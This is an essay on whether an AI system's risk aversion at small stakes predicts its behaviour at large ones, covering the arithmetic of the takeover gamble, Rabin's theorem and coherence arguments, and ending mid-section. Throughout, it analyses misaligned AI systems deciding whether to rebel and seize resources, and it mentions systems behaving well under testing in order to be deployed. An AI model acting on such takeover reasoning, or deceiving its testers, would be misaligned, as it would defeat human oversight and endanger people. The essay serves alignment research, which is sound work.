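# Do arguments from utility curvature apply to AI systems that act on heuristics?

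## What restraint at small stakes is taken to show

A curvature argument is an inference from an agent's choices at small stakes to the choices it would make at large ones. It relies on the agent's utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, and in particular on the function's curvature, which is how fast the value of an extra unit of resources (a dollar, an hour of computing time) falls or rises as the agent's holdings grow. The reasoning comes from the economics of risk, where it describes people. AI safety researchers have taken it up because it seems to offer a way around a limit on testing. Whether it works for AI systems depends on whether they have a utility function of the right kind or act instead on a loose collection of learned rules.

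Suppose a developer runs a language model as an agent, with access to tools such as a browser and a bank account. In repeated tests, the model leaves alone a few dollars it could have skimmed, and it turns down bets with good odds in favour of smaller sure payments. Both are cases of restraint, which here means declining a risky or forbidden gain in favour of a safer or permitted option. But the stakes, meaning how much the model can gain or lose by its choice, are small. The developer wants to know whether the model would also decline an enormous gain, up to control of most of the world's resources. She cannot test this by offering the model a real choice, because a failure would itself be a catastrophe.

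Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only where bad behaviour does limited damage, but they have to rely on it where the damage could be irreversible. Fewer tests are safe as systems improve, because a system that is very good at hacking or persuasion has dangerous options in a growing number of ordinary settings. Carlsmith does not think such inferences are hopeless. He is confident, for example, that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. But that confidence comes from long experience with Bob and with human beings generally, and nobody has comparable experience with trained models.

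Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models on economic decision tasks and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically makes models more cautious about risk. A ten percent rise in a model's ethics score went with a two to eight percent fall in its willingness to take risks, and the caution persisted when prompts pushed against it. Caution at small stakes is therefore a real and fairly stable feature of current models, but what it indicates about much larger stakes is disputed.

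### Probability, utility and the bend in the curve

This report returns throughout to two choices. The first, the small gamble, is between $40 for sure and a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. An option's probability-weighted value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble's value is $50, so an agent that goes by this value alone takes it. Economists call such an agent risk-neutral, while a risk-averse agent takes the $40.

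A utility function accounts for that second choice by giving each outcome a score that can differ from its dollar value. The agent prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. If $0 scores 0, $40 scores 45 and $100 scores 80, the gamble averages 40 and the sure payment scores 45, so the agent declines to gamble. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (Yass, 2024) defines utility over resources as how good an outcome the agent could bring about with a given quantity of them. By that definition, an agent that cares only about paperclips, or only about following instructions, still has a utility function over dollars.

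The scores in the example form a concave curve when plotted against resources, rising with each extra dollar but by less each time. A risk-neutral agent has a straight line, because it values the millionth dollar as much as the first. An agent with a convex curve, for whom each extra dollar adds more than the one before, seeks out risk. Yass illustrates the extreme case with a story about an agent whose utility doubles with every added unit of resources. It already controls the whole earth except for one townhouse, whose occupant has a bomb that would destroy everything. The agent tries to seize the house even though its best plan has only one chance in eighty billion of working.

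Yass is undecided about whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) would have a concave or convex utility curve. An agent that does the best projects first naturally has a concave curve, because its returns diminish as those projects run out. The curve might be convex if training boosts the reward for small late advances to make up for the diminishing returns.

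Risk aversion comes in degrees, and a risk-averse agent does not refuse every bet. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) try to train risk aversion into language models. Their target agent takes the sure $40 in the small gamble but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. Risk aversion is also different from honesty. An extremely risk-averse agent might prefer stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success to working for a larger payment that it might not receive. In tests, declining risky gains and declining forbidden gains usually go together because the forbidden gain is usually the risky one, but an agent can do one without the other.

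### Rebellion as a gamble

The second recurring choice, the takeover gamble, comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that a misaligned system would accept modest pay rather than rebel. In the gamble, a misaligned system that cooperates with humans has a 51% chance of receiving $394 and a 49% chance of receiving nothing because the humans break the deal. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of gaining resources worth W, an arbitrarily large sum, and a 50% chance of ending with nothing. These probabilities are the system's own estimates.

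An attempt to seize the world is a bet because it can fail, and a system that fails can expect its developers to shut it down or retrain it, so it loses whatever it would have earned by cooperating. Forethought adds that a system partway through training has special reasons for doubt, because an apparent opportunity might be a test and monitors might be watching. In Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a takeover attempt likewise has to make sense from the AI's perspective, which requires the AI to see a realistic chance of success. But a system that is nearly certain of winning faces no real gamble, and Forethought concedes that offers of payment would not restrain it.

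In expected money, cooperation is worth about $201 and rebellion is worth half of W, so a risk-neutral system rebels once W exceeds roughly $402. If such a system had an even chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to secure its cooperation. Forethought's example agent, however, cooperates for $394, no matter how large W is. That sum is just enough to make cooperation the better option under the agent's utility curve, which is concave and has constant absolute risk aversion. Cooperation is only one percentage point more likely than rebellion to pay anything, so the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

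### Two opposite forecasts

Return to the developer with her record of small refusals. People draw two contrary lessons from records like hers.

One inference from restraint at small stakes is that it will hold at large ones. A model that prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 already gets less from its second $50 than from its first. If its utility curve keeps flattening, an extra billion dollars will add almost nothing long before the prize reaches the size of a national economy, and the model will not accept a fair chance of losing a decent payment to get it. This is also the hope behind Forethought's proposal, but Thornley and MacAskill want to train the flattening in deliberately rather than assume it is already there.

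The contrary lesson is that the restraint will fail once the prize is large enough to outweigh the risk. On this reading, the model left the few dollars alone because they were not worth the chance of getting caught, but W would be. A system that is going to rebel would then also have a clean record at small stakes, so the record is not reassuring. Much also depends on how highly the system values the peaceful option. A reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that misaligned systems would value it at very close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and humans would probably fail to commit to sharing. If so, the system has little to lose, and a prize need not be astronomical to tempt it.

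If one grants the rest, the difference between the two forecasts is whether the utility function is bounded above, meaning that no quantity of resources can push the score past some fixed limit. A concave function can be bounded or unbounded, as two hypothetical agents show. Both give $1 a score of 0 and add one point for every tenfold increase, so $10,000 scores 4 and $1 million scores 6, but the second agent's scores stop rising at 7, which it reaches at $10 million. Both prefer a sure $10,000 to a 50% chance of $1 million with $1 otherwise, since the gamble averages only 3. If the prize rises to $1 billion, the gamble averages 4.5 for the uncapped agent, which takes it. For the capped agent, the average can never exceed 3.5, whatever the prize, so it keeps the $10,000.

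These two agents behave identically on every choice with prizes up to $10 million, so no amount of testing in that range would tell them apart. Beyond it, only one of them is safe in the relevant sense. Forethought makes the general point that without a ceiling on utility, some payoff will always be large enough to make a system rebel, however generous and credible the offer and however poor its odds. A curve can also change shape. Yass speculates that the human curve is convex at first, then concave, then straight at the extremes. Reaching either forecast from a small-stakes record therefore requires an assumption about how the curve continues past the last observation.

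### Systems that may have no curve

Both forecasts assume that the system has a utility curve that can be extrapolated. They treat it as a maximizer, meaning that its choices fit the maximization of expected utility under one stable utility function, though it need not calculate anything explicitly. For example, a maximizer that takes the sure $40 in the small gamble would make the equivalent choice if the same amounts and odds came up in a salary negotiation or a decision about suppliers, because its choices depend only on the outcomes and their probabilities.

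The alternative is a heuristic policy, a set of learned responses that are triggered by features of the situation and need not fit any single utility function over resources. For example, a model might learn two habits in training. When a prompt lists options with percentages beside them, it picks the one most likely to pay. When a task mentions a growth target, it goes for the biggest number. This model also takes the sure $40, though no utility curve produces its choices, and nobody could distinguish it from the maximizer on a test made up of such menus. But it gambles when the same odds appear in a business plan with a growth target.

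Dhoot and colleagues have this difference in mind when they aim for "a standing preference, not a rule attached to one particular kind of prompt". They also give some reason to think the worry is practical. Models that had learned caution from menu-style questions often put the entire budget on the gamble when they had to propose their own allocation. This test changed the format rather than the size of the prize, so it provides little direct evidence about takeover, but it does show that restraint can depend on the form of the question.

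Real systems may well lie between these two types. Exact maximization is generally too hard to compute, and Forethought grants that real systems could only approximate it and that their preferences might be "messy, context dependent, and not well-described by any simple utility function". A model might follow something like a steady curve for everyday sums of money and use rules elsewhere.

For a system towards the heuristic end, a different hypothesis is that its conduct at high stakes would depend on how salient and how familiar such stakes were in its training. Salience is how strongly a feature of the situation, such as the size of a prize, influences the system's response. Familiarity is how well the cases it trained on cover the stakes it now faces. When a situation is unlike anything seen in training, the system is out of distribution, and any regularity in its behaviour has to carry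 over without having been trained there, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalization. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) reports that caution learned at low stakes carried over in part to hypothetical astronomical ones. How far such generalization can go is contested, even among those working on the idea. Under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter found the kind of generalization the proposal needs somewhat implausible for badly misaligned systems, and one of the proposal's two authors told another reader that he was unsure whether it would hold for superintelligent systems far outside their training.

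The hypotheses make different predictions about the takeover gamble. A model might face the gamble as an explicit choice with a trillion-dollar prize, or as a series of routine administrative steps, such as copying credentials and widening a permission, with no dollar figure attached. A maximizer that understood both situations and assigned them the same odds would make the same choice in both. A heuristic policy might balk at the trillion dollars because the offer resembles a scam or a test, but carry out the administrative steps as routine. Or it might accept the explicit offer, if training had rewarded choosing large numbers. Forethought describes a related failure, in which a system is cautious at roulette, where the probabilities are clear, but not when it considers rebellion, where they are unclear.

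The heuristic hypothesis is less definite than the curvature argument, because it predicts neither restraint nor its absence until someone specifies what the training contained and which cues the system picked up from it. But it changes which evidence is worth collecting. If the developer's model is a maximizer, more small gambles of the same kind help her estimate its utility curve over the range they cover. If it acts on heuristics, she would learn little more from a thousand such gambles than from a hundred. She would learn more by varying how the choice is presented and how large the stakes appear.

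## How a utility curve links small choices to large ones

If the developer's model maximizes utility, the same utility curve determines its choices between small sums and between enormous ones, so she can learn about the large choices by observing the small ones. A few small choices are enough to work out the curve if she already knows which family of curves it belongs to. The argument is strongest for the family that Forethought recommends as a training target, because a single number describes each curve in it.

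### From a coin flip to the price of cooperation

The family is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). A CARA agent scores a wealth of w dollars as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, sets how sharply the curve bends. Wealth here means everything the agent owns plus the present value of the payments it expects. The score is 0 when the agent has nothing, and it climbs towards a ceiling of 1 that it never reaches. Every extra (ln 2)/α dollars halves the remaining distance to the ceiling (ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.69). With α = 0.01 that sum is about $69, so the score is 0.5 at $69, 0.75 at $139 and already 0.98 at $394.

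The halving works the same way from any starting point. An extra million dollars shrinks every outcome's distance from the ceiling by the same factor, so the ranking of options stays the same. A CARA agent therefore accepts and refuses the same bets with $1 in the bank as with $1 million, and Forethought notes that no other kind of risk aversion has this property. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how much wealth the model assumes it has.

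With α = 0.01, the sure $40 in the small gamble has a utility of 0.330 and the 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.316, so the agent takes the $40. Dhoot and colleagues put the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum the agent values as much as the gamble, at about $38. The developer can estimate α by offering the model the gamble against various sure sums and noting where it switches. If it switches at $38, α is 0.01; at $45, about 0.004; and at $49, about 0.0008.

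She can now turn to the takeover gamble. Let p be the chance that humans pay for cooperation, q the chance that a rebellion succeeds, and x the payment. A broken deal and a failed rebellion both leave the agent with nothing, which scores 0. Cooperation therefore averages p(1 − e^(−αx)), and rebellion averages q(1 − e^(−αW)). When the prize W is enormous, e^(−αW) is practically zero and rebellion averages simply q. The agent cooperates if

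p(1 − e^(−αx)) > q

and solving for x gives the smallest payment that is enough:

x = (1/α) ln(p/(p − q))

With p = 0.51 and q = 0.50, the logarithm is ln 51, or about 3.93. For α = 0.01, the payment is $393.18, which Forethought rounds up to $394. So the developer has used her model's choices about $100 coin flips to calculate the payment for which it would turn down a 50% chance at the universe. That payment would be about $980 for a model that switched at $45 and about $4,900 for one that switched at $49.

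W drops out of the formula because the agent's utility has a ceiling. If a successful rebellion brought only $1,000, the necessary payment would be $392.95, so raising the prize from $1,000 to everything there is adds only 23 cents to the payment. At $1,000 the agent is already within 0.00005 of the highest possible score. Since any large prize is worth nearly the same to it, it prefers a 51% chance of one to a 50% chance of another, larger one. By the same arithmetic, an agent sure of receiving $800 would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%.

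The argument is weakest when p, the chance that humans pay, is close to q, the chance that rebellion succeeds. The required payment grows without limit as the two get closer, and no payment works once q reaches p. It grows slowly, though. With α = 0.01, an agent that gives humans a 90% chance of paying and its own rebellion a 50% chance of succeeding would accept $81. If the gap shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, the price rises only from $393 to about $622. Forethought applies similar reasoning to a single piece of work. If helping with a safety problem would lower a misaligned system's chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral system would want almost 2% of the universe for its help, while a system with α = 0.01 would want $1.99.

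Much weaker curvature can also be enough. In Forethought's second example, α is 0.000001, ten thousand times smaller than before. This agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it is close to risk-neutral at everyday stakes. Its price in the takeover gamble is ten thousand times higher, about $3.93 million by the formula (Forethought gives $3.94 million). Forethought converts this to a wage of about $1,000 a day, assuming the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year. It expects a day of superintelligent labour to be worth much more. But the developer could hardly identify such an agent from small gambles, because it values the 50% chance of $100 at only about an eighth of a cent less than a risk-neutral agent does.

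### Is cooperation really the cautious option?

A cautious agent might not cooperate even if its utility follows this curve. The CARA curve drops steeply below zero. With α = 0.01, being $500 in debt has a utility of about −147, while owning the universe has a utility of 1. Such an agent cares far more about avoiding terrible outcomes than about reaching good ones, so it might want control of the world to be safe.

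Forethought answers with a worked example. An AI with α = 0.01 wants to avoid a catastrophe that has a 20% chance of happening if it cooperates. Rebelling cuts the chance to 10%, because a successful takeover would prevent the catastrophe. The AI still cooperates, because payment would let it offset part of the harm, and its utility curve is so steep that a partial offset is worth nearly as much as full prevention. Humans pay in 51% of cases, so cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe with no offset, slightly less than the 10% under rebellion. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the AI could still spend its payment usefully during the catastrophe. An AI that expected its money to be worthless then would prefer to rebel.

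### Agents that agree on the small gamble

The argument so far assumes a CARA curve. An agent with no wealth and the utility function u(w) = ln(1 + w) has a curve that flattens as wealth grows but has no ceiling. This logarithmic agent assigns a utility of 3.71 to $40 and an expected utility of 2.31 to the gamble, so it takes the $40, just as the α = 0.01 agent does. It is the more cautious of the two, because it would accept any sure sum above about $9 in place of the gamble. Yet it assigns an expected utility of only 3.05 to a 51% chance of $394, and it prefers a 50% chance of W once W exceeds roughly $444.

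The table gives the smallest payment that would secure cooperation from four maximizers in the takeover gamble, for different sizes of prize.

| Prize for rebelling (W) | Risk-neutral | u = ln(1 + w) | CARA, α = 0.000001 | CARA, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $98 | $91 | $98 | $97 |
| $1,000 | $980 | $873 | $980 | $393 |
| $1 million | $980,000 | $763,000 | $967,000 | $393 |
| $1 trillion | $980 billion | $582 billion | $3.93 million | $393 |

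At a prize of $100, the four agents' cooperation costs almost the same. At $1 trillion, one agent would cooperate for less than the price of a laptop, while two would need hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent's caution at small stakes is not even a rough guide to its caution at large stakes. The logarithmic agent is the most cautious of the four in the small gamble, but it would need $582 billion to cooperate at the $1 trillion prize. The agent with α = 0.000001 takes the small gamble, as a risk-neutral agent would, yet it would cooperate for $3.93 million.

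A defender of the curvature argument can fairly reply that better tests would distinguish some of these agents. The logarithmic agent starts taking the small gamble once it has more than $79 in the bank, whereas a CARA agent makes the same choice however much it has. A developer who varied the model's bank balance would notice this difference. She still couldn't distinguish the capped and uncapped agents described earlier, because they differ only beyond the range of her tests.

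The curve's shape at large amounts is also uncertain because an agent's utility curve over dollars depends on its goals and on prices. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average and can always turn one more dollar into one more paperclip, which makes it risk-neutral in dollars. But the exchange rate between dollars and what an AI wants could change with scale. If the AI wanted something that required control of a whole country, its curve might be nearly flat for every sum a developer could offer in a test and then rise steeply.

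### Restraint without any curvature

A maximizer can also leave small sums alone when its utility curve is a straight line. Suppose a risk-neutral agent could take a forbidden gain G, that its developers would catch it with probability c, and that it would then lose K, which might be the value it places on its future pay or on staying in operation. It takes the gain only if

(1 − c)G > cK

which means only if G is larger than cK/(1 − c). With a 20% chance that the developers catch it and a loss of $1,000 if they do, the threshold is $250. The agent would leave $50, $100 or $200 untouched in any number of tests, and it would take $300 at the first opportunity.

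This is the simplest version of the forecast that restraint will fail once the gain is large enough. Higher penalties and better monitoring raise the threshold, but no finite penalty removes it if there is some chance of escaping detection. The penalty K cannot exceed what the developers can take away, while the gain G has no comparable limit. A more capable system might also be better at hiding, which would reduce the probability of detection c and lower the threshold. Large thefts are easier to notice, however, so c might instead rise with the amount stolen, and the threshold would then be higher than tests with small sums suggest. In either case, a record of refusals up to $200 shows only that the threshold is above $200.

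### Rabin's calibration theorem

Economists know the link between small and large refusals mainly from a theorem about people in Rabin's (2000) *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. Suppose that, at every level of wealth, someone would refuse a coin flip that would lose her $100 or win her $110. Rabin proved that if she maximizes expected utility with a concave function, she must also refuse any coin flip that could lose her $1,000, however much she could win. The theorem assumes nothing else about the shape of her utility curve.

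To prove this, call the utility of her last $100 one unit. Since she refuses the flip, the next $110 must be worth at most one unit. She would still refuse if she were $110 richer, so the $110 after that is worth no more than the $100 just below it. Those $100 are the top part of the previous $110, where the curve is flattest, so they are worth at most ten-elevenths of that block. Each further block of $110 is therefore worth at most ten-elevenths of the one before. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + ... adds up to 11, so no gain, however large, can bring her more than 11 units.

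Losing the first $200 lowers her utility by at least 2 units, and each further $200 lowers it by at least a tenth more than the $200 before it. Losing $1,000 takes five such steps, so it lowers her utility by at least 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2 units. An even chance of losing 12.2 units outweighs an even chance of gaining 11, so she refuses the bet.

The argument is shorter for an agent with CARA utility. Such an agent refuses a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $110 if α is about 0.0009 or more. Losing (ln 2)/α dollars doubles the distance between its utility and the ceiling. The utility lost equals the original distance, which is more than any gain could add. The agent therefore refuses any coin flip with a larger possible loss, however large the possible gain. This limit is about $763 at the α where the agent just refuses the original flip, and about $69 for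 the agent with α = 0.01.

Such preferences look strange in a test question that Dhoot and colleagues reproduce. An AI with $70,000 in the bank can choose an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Either way, it loses its whole balance if the gamble fails. The second option is worth about $665,000 more on average, but an agent with α = 0.01 picks the first. When the possible loss is this large, the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the chance of ruin, which is 14% for the first option and 22% for the second.

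Repeating a gamble does not make a CARA agent less cautious, because its certainty equivalents for independent gambles add up. A thousand rounds of the small gamble are therefore worth about $38,000 to the agent with α = 0.01. It would rather have a sure $40,000, even though a thousand rounds would almost certainly pay between $45,000 and $55,000. Forethought considers this an advantage because a CARA agent could not abandon its caution by reasoning that risks even out over many choices or many copies of the same system, as many risk-averse agents could.

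### What Rabin concluded, and how others replied

Rabin treated the large-stakes result as absurd. Plenty of people would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, but hardly anyone would refuse one between losing $1,000 and winning a billion. He concluded that the curvature of utility over wealth cannot explain people's caution about small sums. He favoured loss aversion as the explanation, which means giving a loss from one's present position more weight than an equal gain. Someone who counts losses double turns down the first flip, because the $100 loss weighs as much as a $200 gain. She accepts a flip between losing $1,000 and winning $2,500, and her refusal of the small flip puts no limit on how much a large prize is worth to her.

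This matters for the developer because she uses the same theorem to infer a large refusal from a small one. Applied to people, that inference makes false predictions, so caution at small stakes often comes from something other than a concave utility curve over wealth. Rabin's theorem therefore counts against inferring a utility curve from caution that is already present. It is much less of a problem for the proposal to train CARA into AI systems deliberately. Forethought agrees that CARA is a bad model of human preferences, and wants it as a training target partly because it stays so cautious at high stakes.

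One of the main replies to Rabin came from the economists Cox and Sadiraj. According to Schechter's summary in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), they argue that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. If an agent scores a bet's payoffs without adding them to what it already owns, its refusals at different wealth levels all concern the same short stretch of curve, from a loss of $100 to a gain of $110. The proof's step can then no longer be repeated $110 further up the curve. Some decision theorists object that this abandons expected utility in the usual sense, because judging outcomes as changes from a reference point is the main idea of a rival account, prospect theory.

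The reply protects expected utility from an absurd implication but does not help the curvature argument. If a model scores each payoff separately, we can infer almost nothing from its refusals around $100 about what it would do for a billion dollars.

One can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by questioning whether anyone refuses the flip at every wealth level. The logarithmic agent refuses it only until it owns about $1,100, so the theorem does not apply to it. Giving up expected utility is not enough by itself, because Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general theories of choice that do without it.

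### The premises of the curvature argument

To predict a model's choice in the takeover gamble from its choice in the small gamble, the developer has to assume all of the following. Whether these assumptions hold for trained models is an empirical question.

- The model has one utility function. A single set of scores has to fit all its choices about resources, including those it makes while working on something else.
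- The function is stable across contexts. The curve she measures with menus of gambles must still apply when the model is running a payroll system or has just come across an administrator's password.
- The function is over total resources. The model has to score everything it would end up with, and not the gain or loss in the task at hand. It also has to be clear whose resources count. Forethought considers copies of a model that care about each other's money as much as their own, and copies that do not care about it at all. In the first case paying one copy is enough to keep all of them cooperating, and in the second humans have to pay every copy.
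- She knows the function's shape beyond the range of her tests. In particular, she has to know whether it has a ceiling and roughly where.
- The model's probabilities are consistent. It has to give the same event the same probability however someone describes the choice, and she needs a fair idea of what its estimates are. If a model with α = 0.01 expects humans to pay with a probability of 51% and raises its estimate of a successful rebellion from 50% to 52%, it will rebel for a large enough prize, and no increase in the payment will prevent it.

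## Whether trained models have one utility function over resources

The curvature argument assumes first of all that a model has a single utility function. There is a theoretical reason to expect this of very capable systems, and it starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's choices fit the maximization of expected utility exactly when its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

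- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity. If X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of something else does not reverse the agent's preference. An agent that prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100 must also prefer a 10% chance of $40 to a 5% chance of $100.
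- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

If an agent meets all four conditions, only the zero point and unit of its utility function are arbitrary. The agent's choices therefore determine the function's curvature, which a developer can in principle measure.

The usual argument that an AI system should meet the conditions is a money-pump argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates it with taxi rides. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will keep paying to travel in a circle. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would save her the fares, so the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. The corresponding argument for AI is that capable systems will not keep wasting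 things they value, so their preferences will end up coherent enough for a utility function to represent them.

### Agents that escape the money pump

Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal to train risk aversion into AI systems, disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems*. He reviews the results that writers on AI safety usually cite and concludes that none proves the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about wasted resources. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects avoiding wasteful policies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

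Thornley mainly disputes the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what he calls a preferential gap, and no utility function represents her preferences.

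In the money pump against her, she starts with the egg and a dollar, and someone offers to swap them for the album. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. The same person then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. If she accepts again, she is a dollar poorer. But her preferences never require her to accept. She can follow a policy of not choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, and so keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy defeats every money pump for completeness without her having to act against any preference. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. He adds that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three conditions, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

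A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title was plainly wrong and wanted a stronger case against completeness. The disagreement is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. Several exist if the term covers any proof that avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour leads to some kind of consistency. But the developer from the earlier sections needs the stronger claim that a capable model will have a complete utility function, and Thornley seems right that nobody has proved it.

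### Utility over what?

Rohin Shah raised a different objection in 2018, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if outcomes are whole histories of the world. We can give a score of 1 to every history in which the agent acts exactly as it actually does, and 0 to all the others. The model that picks the most likely payoff from a menu, but goes for the biggest number when a task mentions a growth target, perfectly maximizes a utility function of this kind. But we would have to know what the model does at high stakes before we could write the function down, so the function can't help us predict that behaviour.

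Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still pressure toward coherent preferences. For resources, this pressure could come from trading losses. Suppose a model sells a 50% chance of $100 for $40 when the choice is presented as a menu, but pays $48 for the same chance when it appears in a business plan. A trading partner who can arrange both trades makes $8 each time. Training that tracked the model's profits would discourage this, but only for the sums and settings in which the model trades, and nobody trains a model on real choices about controlling the world.

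The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome, which matters more for the curvature argument than whether the model is coherent. A model that refuses to profit from fraud can meet all four conditions if "$1,000 honestly earned" and "$1,000 from fraud" are different outcomes to it. Nobody can exploit it for treating them differently, because it gets what it cares about. But no single curve gives the value of $1,000 to this model, and its refusal to steal $10 does not show how quickly the value of a dollar falls as its holdings grow. The curvature argument needs a utility function over resources, and a proof that capable agents maximize some utility function would not show that they have one of that kind.

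### What training reinforces

Coherence arguments describe where a capable agent might end up, but the way developers train these systems is also relevant. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a scoring process assigns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that the computations behind well-rewarded behaviour become more likely to run again in similar circumstances. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that nothing in this procedure requires the network to want reward, or even to represent it. Reward determines which habits the network acquires, but those habits may concern something other than reward.

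Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, builds on this. It holds that training produces many separate influences on decisions, called shards, and that each becomes active in situations like those in which it led to reward. A model trained on office work might acquire one shard for balancing accounts, one for avoiding anything that looks like fraud, and one for finishing the task. Together, these could lead the model to handle ordinary sums of money steadily and sensibly. In an unfamiliar situation, a different mixture of shards might be active, and no utility curve over dollars would predict the result.

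One reply is that heavy training on very varied tasks should favour a general strategy over many specific ones. A system that works out what the graders want and does it will score well even on tasks for which it has no ready habit. In their 2025 behavioral selection model, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris allow for either a general strategy or many specific ones. They treat motivations as patterns inside the network that gain or lose influence according to how well the resulting behaviour scores. Since training selects on behaviour, it cannot separate motivations that lead to the same behaviour.

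At least three kinds of system could therefore have produced the developer's record of small refusals. One pursues high scores and has learned that graders dislike reckless bets. Another seeks resources for its own project and behaves well under testing so that its developers will deploy it. A third has no overall aim, only a collection of context-specific drives that together score well. All three take the sure $40. The system with its own project is the most likely to have a utility function over resources, but its test answers would reflect what it predicts the testers want to see, while the score-seeker's would reflect the graders' preference for caution. A curve could therefore fit any of these records closely without measuring how much the system values resources.

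### Evidence for a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to test whether models have utility functions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" and "You receive $500,000" to a fall in global poverty. They then made 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of these outcomes. They asked each question ten times in most experiments, and always presented each pair in both orders.

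To these choices they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, an outcome whose utility is one unit higher wins about 76% of the time. When these utilities correctly predict choices that played no part in the fitting, one ranking with some noise describes the model well.

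The fit improved steadily as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate in larger models. This suggests that the rankings are not merely a by-product of the fitting.

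Critics objected to the forced choice because some models often pick the option with a certain letter, whatever the option is. Mazeika and colleagues found this even in strong models when preferences were weak, with GPT-4o leaning towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. They argue that a model that always chooses the same letter is indifferent between the options but has to answer. In support, they show that the fitted utilities predict other choices much better when answers are averaged over both orders of the options, which turns same-letter answers into a 50–50 split.

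This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it does not establish completeness, because a model with a preferential gap would also split 50–50. To distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, one would have to improve one option slightly, as in Thornley's egg and dollar example, and see whether the model then prefers it.

The objection that wording drives the results is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, question phrasing and option labels, and placed the question inside long software engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. But every version asked the model to choose between two described outcomes, so this shows stability only within that format.

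### From a ranking to a curve

A stable ranking is very weak evidence about curvature, because only choices involving risk reveal how curved a utility function is. Anyone who likes money ranks $100 above $40 and $40 above $10. All four maximizers share that ranking, but their price for cooperating rather than pursuing a trillion-dollar prize ranged from $393 to $980 billion.

Mazeika and colleagues measured models' utilities for lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared them with the probability-weighted utility of the outcomes. The average discrepancy was smaller in larger models. The same was true for uncertain events with no stated odds. For example, larger models' utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the weighted average of their utilities for the individual candidates winning. Of the study's evidence, this best supports the curvature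 argument. But the discrepancy is averaged over many kinds of outcome, and the takeover gamble depends on the difference between a 51% chance and a 50% chance. A discrepancy that hardly matters in general could easily outweigh that one-point difference.

They also fitted curves to quantities. For N units of some good, they used the formula

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

which means that every doubling of N adds the same utility. It often fitted very well, although they dropped the goods for which the error was too large. For GPT-4o, the goods included human lives in different countries and the wellbeing of various people and AI systems. Read literally, this would be bad news for anyone hoping that restraint will hold, since a logarithmic curve has no ceiling.

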